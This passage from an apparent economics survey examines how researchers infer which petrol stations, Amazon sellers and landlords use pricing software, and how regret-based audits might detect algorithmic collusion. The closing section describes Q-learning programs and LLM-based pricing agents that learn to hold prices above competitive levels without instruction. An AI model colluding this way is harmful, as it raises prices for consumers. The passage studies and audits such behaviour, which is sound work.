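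A straightforward comparison found no effect. Margins at flagged stations were within a tenth of a cent of those elsewhere, after adjusting for fixed differences between stations and for conditions common to all stations in each month. Assad and colleagues regard this as misleading because stations choose whether to adopt. Flagged stations were in more densely populated areas and had more competitors. A station might also buy software just as a new rival starts to reduce its margin, which could cancel out any increase from the software.

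To get round this, they used an instrumental variable, which affects whether a station adopts software but has no other effect on its margin. Their instrument was the share of the brand's other stations that the test had flagged. A brand's head office might negotiate a deal with a software company, train staff or pay part of the cost, and one station's local troubles would not normally prompt it to do so. Individual owners still have a say. When Mobil introduced contactless payment in the 1990s, they had to buy pumps costing up to $17,000 each and got a rebate of $1,000 per pump.

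The method essentially divides the extra rise in margins at brands with more flagged stations by the extra share of stations flagged. The September 2020 version estimated that adoption raised a station's average margin by 0.7 cents a litre, or 9%. In duopolies, it estimated a rise of 2.2 cents a litre when both stations adopted.

The figures changed as the researchers revised the study. In the version published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) cover markets with three stations as well as two, and again find that margins rise only if every station in the market adopts the software. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), had already described the study's method and results in a short article with the same title in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. In that article, the markers of adoption are the number of price changes, the speed of response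 to rivals, and the reactions to shocks in the oil price and the local weather.

| Version | Rule for an adopter | Stations flagged | Margin at adopting stations | Margin where all local stations adopt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assad and colleagues, September 2020 | two of three markers within eight weeks | about 30% | up 9% | up 28% (two stations) |
| Assad and colleagues, December 2020 | two of three markers within four weeks | about 30% | up 9% | up 38% (two stations) |
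| Journal version, as described by Clark and Ershov | two of four markers within four weeks | about 20% | up about 15% | up almost 40% (two or three stations) |

The change of markers is an improvement because it drops the size of price changes, which removes the arithmetic link that makes the earlier matches hard to interpret.

People who cite the study often mix up its versions. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) gives 28% as the 2024 result. Manne, Auer and colleagues (2025), in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, cite the 2024 article but give 9% and 38%, the figures from the December 2020 version. MSI's (2024) announcement of a talk by Ershov puts the rise at 30% in markets with two or three stations. Every version reports a rise, but its size depends on methodological choices that nobody could check against a list of real adopters.

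Sampling error adds a lot more uncertainty. The 2.2-cent estimate for duopolies has a standard error of 0.9 cents, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 4.0 cents, or from 5% to 50% of the average margin.

### Is there really no effect on monopolies?

Software could raise margins without weakening competition, for instance by predicting demand better, but then stations with no local rival should benefit too. In the September 2020 version, margins at those stations showed no statistically significant change, while margins at stations with competitors rose by 0.8 cents. The researchers concluded that the software works by changing competition.

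The numbers are less clear than this suggests. The estimated gain for monopolists was 0.4 cents with a standard error of 0.5, so the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.6 cents to a gain of about 1.4. That range includes the 0.8 cents that other stations gained. The effect may therefore be the same in both groups, even though it was detectable in only one. The difference between the groups, 0.4 cents, is smaller than its standard error.

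The results also depend on how a monopoly is defined. When the researchers instead counted any station without a rival within one kilometre, monopolists' margins rose, and the increase for other stations was only 25% larger. They argue that this definition is too loose because many of these stations have a competitor perhaps 1.5 or 2 kilometres away. That is a fair point about rural Germany, but drivers also cross postcode boundaries, so both definitions are imperfect. The researchers repeated the analysis for rural areas alone, where postcodes are larger, and again found no effect on monopolists.

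The duopoly comparison supports the paper's interpretation better. The estimated change was −0.3 cents with one adopter and +2.2 cents with two, a large gap, though both estimates are imprecise.

### How wrong labels can inflate the result

Assad and colleagues acknowledge that they probably missed some adopters, and they therefore describe their estimates as lower bounds. That would be right for a simple comparison, because the missed adopters' margins also rise, which shrinks the gap between the groups. With an instrumental variable, however, missing some adopters makes the estimate too high.

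Suppose software adds 1 cent to a station's margin, and Brand A installs it at 60% of its stations and Brand B at 20%. Average margins rise by 0.6 cents at A and 0.2 cents at B, a difference of 0.4 cents. If the labels are perfect, the shares of stations flagged as using the software differ by 40 percentage points, and dividing 0.4 cents by 0.40 gives the correct effect of 1 cent.

Now suppose the test flags only 60% of real adopters and also flags 20% of non-adopters. It will flag 44% of A's stations and 28% of B's. Margins still differ by 0.4 cents, because the mistakes in the labels don't affect what drivers pay, but the flagged shares now differ by only 16 points. The estimate becomes 0.4 ÷ 0.16, or 2.5 cents. In general, if the error rates are the same at every brand,

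*estimated effect = true effect ÷ (share of adopters flagged − share of non-adopters flagged)*

Missed adopters alone can inflate the estimate. With no false positives, a test that catches 60% of adopters turns a true effect of 1 cent into an estimate of about 1.7 cents. If the false-positive rate in the September 2020 version was between 21% and 26%, as the chance calculation suggests, even a test that caught every adopter would overstate the effect by roughly a quarter to a third. The duopoly estimates have the same problem, but it is more complicated because they rely on two labels per market.

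Wrong labels of this kind can't create an effect where none exists, because a true effect of zero stays zero after the division. They make the sizes of the 9% and 28% effects less reliable but don't change their direction.

A second instrument also casts doubt on the magnitudes. The researchers repeated the station-level analysis using the quality of local broadband, since the software needs a reliable connection. The estimated rise in margins was about five times as large, which would be around 3.5 cents on an average margin of 7.9 cents. The researchers note that broadband quality varies less than their main instrument and has a weaker influence on adoption. Two instruments can also give different results because they pick up different kinds of station. Even so, a fivefold gap makes it hard to treat the estimated effect of the software as precise.

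### Brands, rivals and the calendar

A more serious objection is that the main instrument may detect brand-wide changes in pricing policy instead of software adoption. If a brand told all its stations to change prices more often and compete less fiercely, the test would flag many of them and their margins would rise. The method would then attribute the rise to software, even if no station had bought any. Shell's price matching shows that brands do make such changes.

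Assad and colleagues have three replies. When they removed every postcode with a Shell station, the average effect fell only from 0.7 to 0.5 cents. They also found that, for brands of a given size, the share of flagged stations was unrelated to the kind of places where the brand operated. Finally, a nationwide order should affect a brand's stations at about the same time, but the flagged share grew gradually and had reached only about a third at the five biggest brands by the end of 2018. Petrol stations in Ontario adopted electronic payment at a similarly uneven pace in the 1990s.

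The Shell check is the most convincing of these, at least for the one policy change the researchers knew about. The gradual spread is weaker evidence because the rule flags a station only if two noisy break dates fall close together. It might therefore flag only a third of a brand's stations even if all of them changed on the same day.

Rules that apply to every station could cause the same confusion. In March 2026, Germany's economics ministry proposed letting stations raise prices only once a day. If that rule took effect, the number and size of price changes would probably shift abruptly in the same week at thousands of stations, and a test like this one would wrongly classify them as having adopted pricing software.

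A station might also look like an adopter only because its neighbour is one. If the station across the road starts changing its price nine times a day, a manager who watches it will change prices more often too. The researchers answer that both stations in a duopoly would then be flagged together, which usually doesn't happen. Of roughly 1,300 duopolies, about 700 had no flagged station and 450 had only one. In about 40, both stations appeared to adopt in the same month, and excluding these did not change the results.

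This shows that the test doesn't flag rivals automatically, but random flagging would also produce many duopolies with one flagged station. About 30% of the stations in these markets were flagged. If the flags had fallen at random, about 560 duopolies would have had one flagged station and about 120 would have had two (again the present author's calculation). The study found 450 and 179. The surplus of pairs could mean that software spreads locally, that some rivals were only responding to an adopter, or that something else changed in the neighbourhood.

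The timing of the breaks is the best substitute for ground truth. Most of the matched breaks fell in mid-2017, when trade publications suggest the software became widely available. The researchers didn't build that date into the test, so the agreement is evidence that many stations adopted the software, but it doesn't show which of the stations that changed that summer did so because of a program. The date itself is also uncertain. In the abstract of a 2022 paper on the method, *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets*, the same four researchers write that the software was "supposedly" introduced in 2017.

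A stricter check required a station's pricing of both E10 and diesel to change within the same eight weeks. The station-level results held up. The duopoly estimates stayed close to the originals but became much less precise, since only 61 markets had two adopters under this definition. The check guards against random breaks in one fuel's pricing, but it does little to rule out a new manager or a new brand policy, either of which would probably affect both fuels.

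### Do slow increases point to learning software?

In duopolies where both stations had adopted pricing software, margins barely changed for about a year, then rose to a peak about 3 cents above the starting level 20 to 22 months after the second adoption. Learning programs also take a long time to settle on high prices in simulations, so the researchers see the delay as a sign that the software had learned not to compete. If it had just been bad at competing, margins should have been high from the start.

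The dates fit this account imperfectly. The sample for margins ends in January 2019, so a market can be observed 20 months after both stations adopted only if they had done so by May 2017. The peak therefore comes entirely from early adopters, and for some of them the supposed adoption came before the software was widely on sale. Some stations may well have bought it early, but the date it became widely available is least useful for confirming adoption in the markets that produce the peak. There are also only 84 monthly observations after month 23.

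People can also take a long time to learn to coordinate. Assad and colleagues compare the gradual rise in German margins to cartels in vitamins and Canadian bread, and to the Australian petrol market that David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos studied in *Learning to Coordinate* (2019). Using 15 years of prices for every station in one city, Byrne and de Roos describe a transition of about three years in which the dominant firms led price increases and experimented with prices until the others knew what to expect, and margins rose. Their explanation doesn't depend on pricing software. If human managers can gradually raise margins through trial and error, a gradual rise in Germany can't by itself show that software learned to coordinate.

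The size of the margin increase also doesn't show whether pricing software caused it. In UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits*, Byrne estimates that a change in Australian price cycles raised margins by roughly 30%, and compares this to documented cases of algorithm-assisted collusion. The article describes four major retailers that used delay as a bargaining tool.

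Evidence on how stations reacted to each other is more specific. In the December 2020 version, a station in a market with two adopters became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The more expensive of the two stations also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. This would be expected if undercutting had stopped being profitable. Some of this evidence is circular, because fast responses are one of the markers used to classify a station as an adopter. But that marker doesn't distinguish price cuts from price rises, so it doesn't explain why only the response to cuts changed.

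### What kind of software, and who was in charge?

Even if the researchers had identified every adopter correctly, they still wouldn't know which program each station used, whether two neighbours used the same one, or whether owners let it set prices unsupervised. Clark and Ershov report that, according to the developers, a large majority of customers let the software run without human intervention, but developers have an obvious reason to say so.

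People were less willing to leave pricing software alone in a laboratory experiment. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) let participants choose whether to use a pricing algorithm. Many did, but participants repeatedly overrode its decisions or undercut its prices, which discouraged others from adopting it. The experiment found only limited evidence that the algorithm made collusion more likely. The paper acknowledges that real firms might adopt the software more readily if they expect it to be profitable, so the result may understate the risk of collusion.

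Recent critics of regulation have paid little attention to the problem with the labels. Manne and colleagues, whose policy centre has filed court briefs against broad theories of algorithmic collusion, argue that algorithms mostly amplify whatever competition or coordination a market already has. They want authorities to look for actual agreements between firms. Yet they accept the German estimates and do not dispute how the researchers identified the adopters.

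The researchers proposed in 2020 and again in 2023 that competition authorities take a census of the pricing software that petrol stations use, but a random sample would be enough to test the method. If an authority asked a few hundred flagged stations and a few hundred others what they used and when they installed it, it could estimate the share of adopters that the test catches and the share of non-adopters that it flags by mistake. Correcting for those errors would give a better estimate of how much the software raised margins.

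## Amazon sellers and US landlords: inferred and documented use of pricing software

The study of German petrol stations had no list of real software users to check its labels against. Research on two other markets shows how much such a list matters. On Amazon, outsiders have mostly had to infer from prices which sellers use pricing software. In the US rental market, many software companies and their customers had announced which landlords used which software, so researchers could identify the users from records and use rents only to measure the software's effect.

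### Amazon sellers that follow a rival's price

Many independent sellers can offer the same product on one Amazon page. In *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace*, Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2016) recorded sellers' prices every 25 minutes for 1,641 best-selling products, over 12 weeks in 2014 and six weeks in 2015. They reasoned that a pricing program would usually take rivals' prices into account, so they looked for sellers whose prices followed one of three targets: the lowest price among other sellers, the second-lowest, or Amazon's own.

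They measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each price with its rank and checks how well the two sets of ranks agree. With *n* pairs of prices and no ties, the formula is

*ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))*

A value of 1 means that the two series rank every moment in the same order, and 0 means no relationship. Chen and colleagues labelled a seller algorithmic if its correlation with a target was at least 0.7, with a p-value of at most 0.05, and the seller had changed the product's price at least 20 times. They found 543 such sellers, and would have found 918 with a minimum of 10 changes.

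The 543 sellers were 2.4% of all sellers in the data, but 38% of those that had changed a price at least 20 times. *Algorithmic Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites the study as finding that more than a third of the sellers had automated their pricing. This leaves out the 20-change minimum and makes the share about 16 times too large.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they had no ground truth. They could see prices but not whether a seller had connected a program to Amazon's systems, so nobody knows how many of the 543 labels are right.

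### How a person could pass the same test

Twenty price changes in 12 weeks is about one every four days, and 20 in six weeks is about one every two days. A person who checks competitors' prices each morning could make changes that often by hand.

Sellers who are slow to follow a rival's price can also pass the correlation threshold. Suppose the cheapest rival charges £20, £22, £24, £26, £25 and £23 for a kettle on six successive days. A shop owner looks up that price every evening and charges it the next day, so the owner's prices are £19, £20, £22, £24, £26 and £25. The rival's prices have ranks 1, 2, 4, 6, 5 and 3, and the owner's have ranks 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 5. The squared differences between the ranks add up to 10, which gives a correlation of 1 − 60 ÷ 210, or 0.71, and this passes the threshold despite the one-day delay.

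The p-value offers little protection against false positives. Six prices are too few for a significant result, but a snapshot every 25 minutes over six days yields about 345 observations, nearly all of them repeats of the one before. The usual p-value calculation assumes that these observations are independent, the same mistake that inflates break tests, and the paper describes no correction.

A correlation doesn't show who is following whom. If a person sets prices by hand and a rival's program copies them, the two prices move together and the test may flag the person as using software. Shared wholesale costs can also correlate prices.

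A fixed price-matching rule that the seller typed in would pass as easily as a program that learns. At the time, Amazon also had an online tool that matched the lowest price once and did not update it afterward. A seller who used it every few days would have looked much like one whose software ran continuously.

The most convincing cases are sellers that changed prices tens or hundreds of times a day, which a person could hardly do across many products. A stricter test that required such frequent changes would flag fewer sellers, but probably with fewer false positives.

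The labels also affect the study's findings about algorithmic sellers. Flagged sellers typically kept a product on sale for 30 days and other sellers for 15, but some of this difference comes from the labeling rule itself, because a seller needs time to make 20 price changes. The price of the offer that Amazon displays by default also changed more often on products with a flagged seller, which is partly to be expected because sellers were flagged for changing prices frequently.

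### Inferring technology from the timing of updates

*Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019) used a different marker, the schedule on which retailers change prices. It studied the five largest online retailers of allergy medicines in its data. Two changed prices within the hour, one daily, and two only early on Sunday mornings. The fastest retailers also responded quickly when slower ones changed their prices.

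Such regular timing is better evidence of automation than a correlation, because few people keep to a schedule that closely, but it reveals only the schedule a firm has chosen. In a letter to the UK's competition authority, MacKay and Brown cite a company that sells repricing within 90 seconds for $249 a month and hourly repricing for $79. Two customers of the same company could therefore appear to have different technology.

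The daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest one for the same products, and the weekly retailers about 30% more. Brown and MacKay explain this with a model in which slow firms know that a faster rival will respond to any price cut, so they have less reason to make one. All firms' prices can then be higher without collusion. In a simulation based on these retailers, average prices were 5% higher than in a market where all firms set prices at the same time. The 5% depends on the model, and retailers may also charge different prices because they attract different customers.

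### Records from a repricing company

Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars and Tacit Collusion* used data from a company that reprices products for online sellers. The data showed when each seller had switched the repricing tool on, to within a few days, which the other two studies' data did not.

On average, sellers that started using repricing software lowered their own prices by about 17%, and market prices fell by nearly 10%. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* also describes "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a price to try to get rivals to follow. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, adopting a resetting strategy eventually raised both competitors' prices and market prices by 11.4%. Repricing software can therefore raise or lower prices depending on the strategy the seller picks, and labeling sellers only as software users would hide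 that difference.

When the start date is known, researchers can also track how a marker changes after a seller adopts the software. In Musolff's data, the number of different prices an offer had in a day rose by about 59% when the seller switched the tool on, but sixty days later it was only about 22% above its level before the switch. Some of this decline may be due to sellers switching the tool off again, but a test that relies on frequent price changes could still miss many long-standing users.

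Musolff did have to infer from prices which offers were going through repeated cycles of small cuts followed by a large increase. The rule was deliberately strict, counting only runs of at least four cycles with at least seven steps each. It misses many real cycles but limits false positives.

Without ground truth, Musolff checked the rule against a theoretical prediction that no seller should cycle alone. When the rule found at least one cycling offer for a product, it found a second 35% of the time. Random noise would produce a second far less often, since the rule found exactly one cycling offer only about 1.5% of the time. In the other 65% of cases, the rule found no partner, perhaps because it missed one or because the data covered only the top 20 offers.

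Sellers with good records may not be representative of the rest. For 4,035 offers whose sellers had also reported their costs, the fall in price was much smaller and not statistically significant. Musolff warns that these sellers may be unusually sophisticated. Knowing that a seller uses a repricing tool also doesn't show whether the tool learns. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* cites a finding that 27% of repricing companies describe their algorithms as self-learning.

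### Finding the landlords that used software

Owners of large US apartment buildings often hire management companies to run them and set the rents. Since the early 2000s, these companies have been able to buy software that recommends a rent for each type of apartment. The two dominant programs until 2017 were YieldStar, owned by the property-software company RealPage, and Lease Rent Option (LRO), owned by the Rainmaker Group. RealPage bought LRO in December 2017.

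In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) compiled by hand a list of management companies that used pricing software. They found names in archived surveys from a housing conference, in the software companies' announcements of new customers, and on management companies' social media pages. They noted which program each management company used and when it started. They then combined the list with yearly rents and occupancy for buildings in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, about 25% of the buildings and 34% of the apartments were using pricing software.

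Calder-Wang and Kim could also check their list against the share of US rentals that RealPage had disclosed as using its products, which implied about 2.55 million apartments in these areas in 2019. The list gave 2.42 million. The close match supports the total, but wrongly included buildings could offset missing ones. The rental data also named only each building's manager as of 2019, so a building that had changed managers might be counted as a user too early. Calder-Wang and Kim argue that this error would make coordination harder to detect.

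A test like the one on Amazon might have missed these landlords. RealPage says its software gives much more weight to a building's own supply and demand than to competitors' rents.

### Were landlords maximising their own profits or joint profits?

During the 2008–2010 recession, buildings with the software charged lower rents and had fewer empty apartments than comparable buildings without it. In the recovery, they charged higher rents and had more empty apartments. The recession result suggests that the software responded faster to falling demand, because coordination alone would have kept rents up. The recovery result fits either a faster response to demand or coordination, since each would raise rents.

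Calder-Wang and Kim tested whether landlords set rents to maximise their own profits or the combined profits of everyone using the same program. Suppose a landlord has 100 tenants who each pay $1,500 a month and cost $1,000 to house, and a $50 rent increase would drive away 10 of them. The landlord would gain $4,500 from the 90 who stay and lose $5,000 on the 10 who leave, a net loss of $500. But if four of the 10 move to a building that uses the same program and earns $500 on each of them, the two landlords' combined profit would rise by $1,500, so a program that maximised joint profits would recommend the increase.

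Outsiders don't know landlords' costs, so the actual test has to work backwards:

1. Estimate how renters choose between apartments. In the ten cities studied, a typical building that raised its rent by 1% would lose about 3.3% of its demand. If all the buildings in the data did so together, they would lose only about 1.3%, because tenants would have fewer alternatives.
2. Calculate the markup over cost that landlords would charge under each theory.
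3. Subtract each markup from the actual rent, which gives the cost that the theory implies.
4. Check whether the implied costs vary with things that should affect markups but not costs, such as how closely nearby buildings resemble this one. If they do, the theory has probably got the markup wrong.

The test then compares how well the two theories do in the last step. A positive statistic favours joint profits, and anything above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. For 2009 to 2017, the statistic was 2.93 for RealPage's users and 2.67 for LRO's. There was no significant evidence of coordination between the two groups. After the merger, the statistic for all users together was 1.48, too low to distinguish full coordination from competition.

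This is better evidence than a rise in rents alone, but it compares only two theories at a time and depends on the model of demand. It also cannot show how coordination came about. The program might maximise joint profits by design, or its developers might have underestimated how readily tenants leave, which would also push rents too high. In *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) investigate another possibility, that rents rose because the software pooled market information.

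Harrington (2024) proposes a test for a different kind of coordination, in which firms decide together whether to buy a supplier's software. The average price among users should rise with the number of users if firms coordinate this decision, and should not depend on that number if they decide independently. Calder-Wang and Kim found higher rents and lower occupancy where more nearby buildings used the same program, but they caution that differences in costs could also produce this pattern.

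### How much did rents rise?

Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination added about $25 a month to the rent of each apartment using the software in 2019. With about 4.2 million such apartments nationwide, this comes to $105 million a month, or about $1.25 billion a year. (The paper gives an annual total of $1.5 billion, which doesn't match its monthly figure.)

The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) also tried to isolate the effect of coordination, but arrived at a much higher number. According to a summary by a housing group, NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*, it put the cost at $70 a month per apartment and more than $3.8 billion in total in 2023. Dividing the total by the yearly cost per apartment gives about 4.5 million apartments using the software, close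 to Calder-Wang and Kim's 4.2 million. The difference is therefore mainly in the estimated effect on each apartment's rent, which is almost three times as large in the Council's analysis.

### What wrong labels would have done

Suppose software adds $25 to the rent, and 25 of 100 otherwise identical buildings use it. A list based on records includes 90% of the buildings that use the software and 3% of those that don't (these rates are invented). About 91% of the listed buildings then use the software, as do 3% of the unlisted ones. Comparing average rents in the two groups gives an estimated effect of about $22.

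Now suppose a test based on rents correctly flags 80% of the buildings that use the software and wrongly flags 20% of those that don't. Then only 57% of the flagged buildings use the software, 8% of the unflagged buildings also use it, and the estimated effect falls to about $12.

This assumes that the labeling mistakes are unrelated to rents, which is unlikely if the labels are inferred from rents. For example, a test might flag buildings whose rents respond quickly to the market. In a boom, rents in those buildings would rise more than in others, whether a program or an alert manager set them. The comparison would then make software appear to raise rents even if it had no effect.

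A list compiled from press releases avoids this circularity, but landlords who use the software may still differ from those who don't. Buildings with the software tended to be newer, taller and more luxurious, so Calder-Wang and Kim compared buildings of similar quality in the same area. As a check, they also predicted each building's adoption from how common the software was in other cities where its management company worked, and found a similar pattern.

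### The case against RealPage

Class-action lawsuits against RealPage and property managers that used its software began in 2022. In August 2024 the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, alleging an "unlawful scheme to decrease competition among landlords". The department had process evidence about how the programs worked. According to Calder-Wang and Kim, its complaint said that YieldStar and its successor, AI Revenue Management, were similar in their code and their use of competitors' data. LRO did not need the same type and amount of private data from competitors' property-management systems.

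The Roosevelt Institute's *Algorithmic Price Fixing and Housing Justice* describes the data the software reportedly collected, including occupancy, lease renewals, discounts and the rents other users charged. Critics and litigants allege that landlords in the same city received similar recommendations based on this shared data, and so could coordinate without talking to each other. Rents alone could not prove this, because landlords who independently watched public listings might also charge similar rents.

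The records also give some evidence of how autonomous the software was. Property managers could accept the recommended rents or review them, and they reportedly accepted 80% to 90%. The software clearly had a lot of influence, but people usually had the final say. The acceptance rate can't show whether managers considered each recommendation or accepted it without thought.

The department settled its case in November 2025, so we don't know what a court would have concluded from the evidence. Lawsuits by state attorneys general, and against other providers such as Yardi, were still under way in February 2026. In the *Iowa Law Review*, McQuade (2025) argues that existing antitrust law doesn't adequately address RealPage's scheme, and wants new legislation to target the features that make such schemes harmful without overburdening the rest of the software.

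Public documents still don't show whether RealPage's program calculated the best rent for each landlord separately or for all its users together. Calder-Wang and Kim suggest that authorities with the power to demand the algorithm could find out, and that a test like theirs could help justify such an investigation.

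## Statistical audits for collusion between pricing algorithms

Calder-Wang and Kim had to model how renters choose apartments before they could test whether landlords were competing. Some computer scientists hope to avoid such modelling by having pricing programs record data that an authority can audit. They want to detect algorithmic collusion, which researchers have studied mostly in simulations.

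### What the simulations found

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let Q-learning programs compete in a simulated market, running each set of conditions 1,000 times. The programs typically settled on prices well above the competitive level and somewhat below what a monopolist would charge. If one program undercut the other, prices stayed low for a period and then gradually returned to the high level. Nobody had told the programs to do this, and they couldn't communicate.

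Calvano and colleagues warn that high prices alone do not prove collusion. Economists usually speak of collusion only if firms keep prices high by rewarding cooperation and punishing undercutting. In an earlier simulation by Waltman and Kaymak, programs without memory held back output even more than programs with memory, although they couldn't punish a rival. The programs without memory had probably failed to learn the best strategy.

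It is unclear how well the result carries over to real markets. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning, although their prices began to rise much earlier. They also changed their prices at the same time, which real sellers rarely do. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) found that collusion weakened when programs updated at different times, but largely survived if each program could see its rival's current price. The paper also cites work by Epivent and Lambin in which programs punished price rises as well as price cuts, even after learning to price below the competitive level, so a price war after a cut is not conclusive evidence of collusion either.

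Language models don't need this long training. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model, set prices against each other. Two agents told to maximise long-run profit charged about 22% more than the competitive price. The markup fell to 10% when one of them pursued only immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less data about its competitor's past prices. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference.

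The way a seller sets up the model also affects whether prices stay high. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a market in which the cheaper of two sellers gets all the customers. Agents that chose a new price every round, after reading a list of both sellers' recent prices, could keep prices high. Agents that saw only a summary of their own results, and set the probability of charging each price over the next 25 rounds, moved towards the competitive price when they played each other. An authority therefore could not tell whether a seller's prices would be competitive even if it knew which model the seller used and what instructions the model had received.

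### Calibrated regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose an audit that doesn't depend on how a program works. Like the tests for bidding rings described earlier, it checks whether a seller keeps passing up easy profits. The measure is calibrated regret, which is how much more the seller would have earned per round by consistently replacing each price it charged with another:

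*R(c) = the maximum over σ of (1 ÷ T) × Σ [(σ(pₜ) − c) × xₜ(σ(pₜ)) − (pₜ − c) × xₜ(pₜ)]*

Here *c* is the cost of one unit, *T* is the number of rounds, and *pₜ* is the price charged in round *t*. The replacement rule *σ* assigns a new price to each old one and may leave some unchanged. The quantity *xₜ(p)* is what the seller would have sold at price *p* in round *t*, given rivals' actual prices in that round. The sum runs over all rounds.

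Suppose a kettle costs a shop £15, and the shop charges £26 on half the days and £20 on the rest. The shop across the road always charges the same.

| | Days at £26 | Days at £20 |
|---|---|---|
| Kettles sold | 4 | 6 |
| Kettles it would have sold at the other price | 10 | 1 |
| Profit | £44 | £30 |
| Profit at the other price | £50 | £11 |

The best replacement rule is to charge £20 whenever the shop charged £26 and to keep the £20 prices unchanged. This would have earned an extra £6 a day on half the days, so the calibrated regret is £3 a day. A seller that is still learning will make some mistakes, so Hartline and colleagues expect only that its regret will shrink towards zero over time.

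A simpler measure compares the seller's profit with what it would have earned from the best single price, but it misses some collusion. In one of their examples, buyers value the products at 0 to 1, and one seller can tell which buyers value both products at no more than 0.5. It charges those buyers 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price would have earned it more, because it gains so much from charging the two groups differently. But it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, and calibrated regret detects this.

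The simpler measure can fail even if neither seller has private information. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, construct a market in which one seller leads a common type of learning program into charging high prices. Both sellers earn more than they could under competition, and neither could have done noticeably better with a single fixed price. In such a case, one seller can have low calibrated regret but both cannot, so the authority has to audit every seller in the market.

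The calculation also takes rivals' prices as given. The kettle shop might keep charging £26 because it expects a price cut to start a price war. That would be a sensible reason, but the audit would still count the lost £6 as regret. Courts have been reluctant to impose such a standard on people. In a 1988 case that Hartline and colleagues quote, Judge Breyer asked how a court could order a firm to set prices without considering its competitors' likely reactions. Hartline and colleagues reply that programs with low calibrated regret already exist and work whatever rivals do, so the law could reasonably require sellers to use them. This seems right for software, but it would make the rules stricter for programs than for people, who may lawfully match a rival's high price.

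### What the auditor needs to know

Besides public prices, this audit requires the seller to hand over how much it sold in each round and the probability that its program assigned to each price. Auditors need these probabilities to estimate what would have happened at prices the seller didn't charge.

Suppose that on each of ten similar days, a program has a 90% chance of charging £26 for a kettle and a 10% chance of charging £20. It charges £20 once and sells 10 kettles that day. To estimate daily sales at £20, the auditor divides those 10 sales by the 10% probability, which gives 100, counts the other nine days as zero, and averages over all ten days. The result, 10 kettles a day, is correct, but only by luck, because in so few days the program might have charged £20 twice or never. Over many days, the errors average out.

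The audit needs more data if the program rarely tries a price. Suppose a program chooses between two prices and gives each at least a 10% chance. The auditor wants to be 95% sure of distinguishing an acceptable regret of 5% of the higher price from a regret of 10%. The formula in the 2025 paper then gives about two million rounds, or nearly four years for a shop that sets its price every minute. That many rounds is enough even in the worst case, so a real audit might need fewer. The researchers acknowledge that the requirement is large and recommend the method for online markets with very frequent sales.

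The auditor needs to know only a range for the seller's costs. Hartline and colleagues calculate the regret for every cost in the range and use the lowest, which gives the seller the benefit of the doubt. If a kettle cost the shop £16 instead of £15, the shop would have earned £40 at either price on a day when it charged £26, and its regret would be zero. Its regret would also be zero at any cost from there up to £18.80. An auditor who knows only that kettles cost between £14 and £17 would therefore pass the shop. If invoices narrowed the range to between £14 and £15.50, the lowest possible regret would be £1.50 a day.

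The 2025 paper shows the same problem in a simulation. In each of 100 runs, two Q-learning programs with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 competed for a million rounds. They mostly settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 under competition. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller fails if the auditor knows its cost but passes if the auditor thinks the cost could be 0.3, even though nobody lied about costs. The paper concludes that authorities may have to investigate what costs are reasonable in each market, which makes an automatic test less appealing.

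### Reducing false positives

A seller fails the 2024 audit if its program never tries some of the possible prices, even if the prices it does charge are competitive. Many honest sellers would fail for this reason. For example, a shop may always charge £19.99 instead of £20, or know from experience that nobody will pay £60 for its kettles.

The 2025 version drops this requirement. If a seller never tried a price, the auditor assumes the highest sales that the rest of the data allow. Raising a price can't increase sales, so a kettle shop that charged £19.99 could not have sold more at £20, and it missed out on at most a penny per kettle. If the seller never tried any lower price either, the auditor assumes that every possible customer would have bought. Hartline and colleagues call the result pessimistic regret, because it is the highest regret consistent with the data. The seller passes if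 even this figure is low.

Some honest sellers will still fail the audit. If the shop had charged £19.99 every day and never tried £25, the auditor would have to assume it could have sold as many kettles at £25, and would calculate a regret of about £5 per kettle. The shop could avoid this by occasionally trying other prices, at a small cost. Hartline and colleagues also show how to estimate the probabilities from the prices themselves if the program changes its behaviour slowly, but the auditor would still need the sales figures.

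As with the tests for bidding rings, an honest seller may fail the audit if its software follows a crude rule. Hartline and colleagues do not see this as a serious problem, since good pricing programs are easy to get and a seller that wants to make money has little reason to use a bad one. That may be true of large online retailers, but small shops often keep using software they set up once and never checked.

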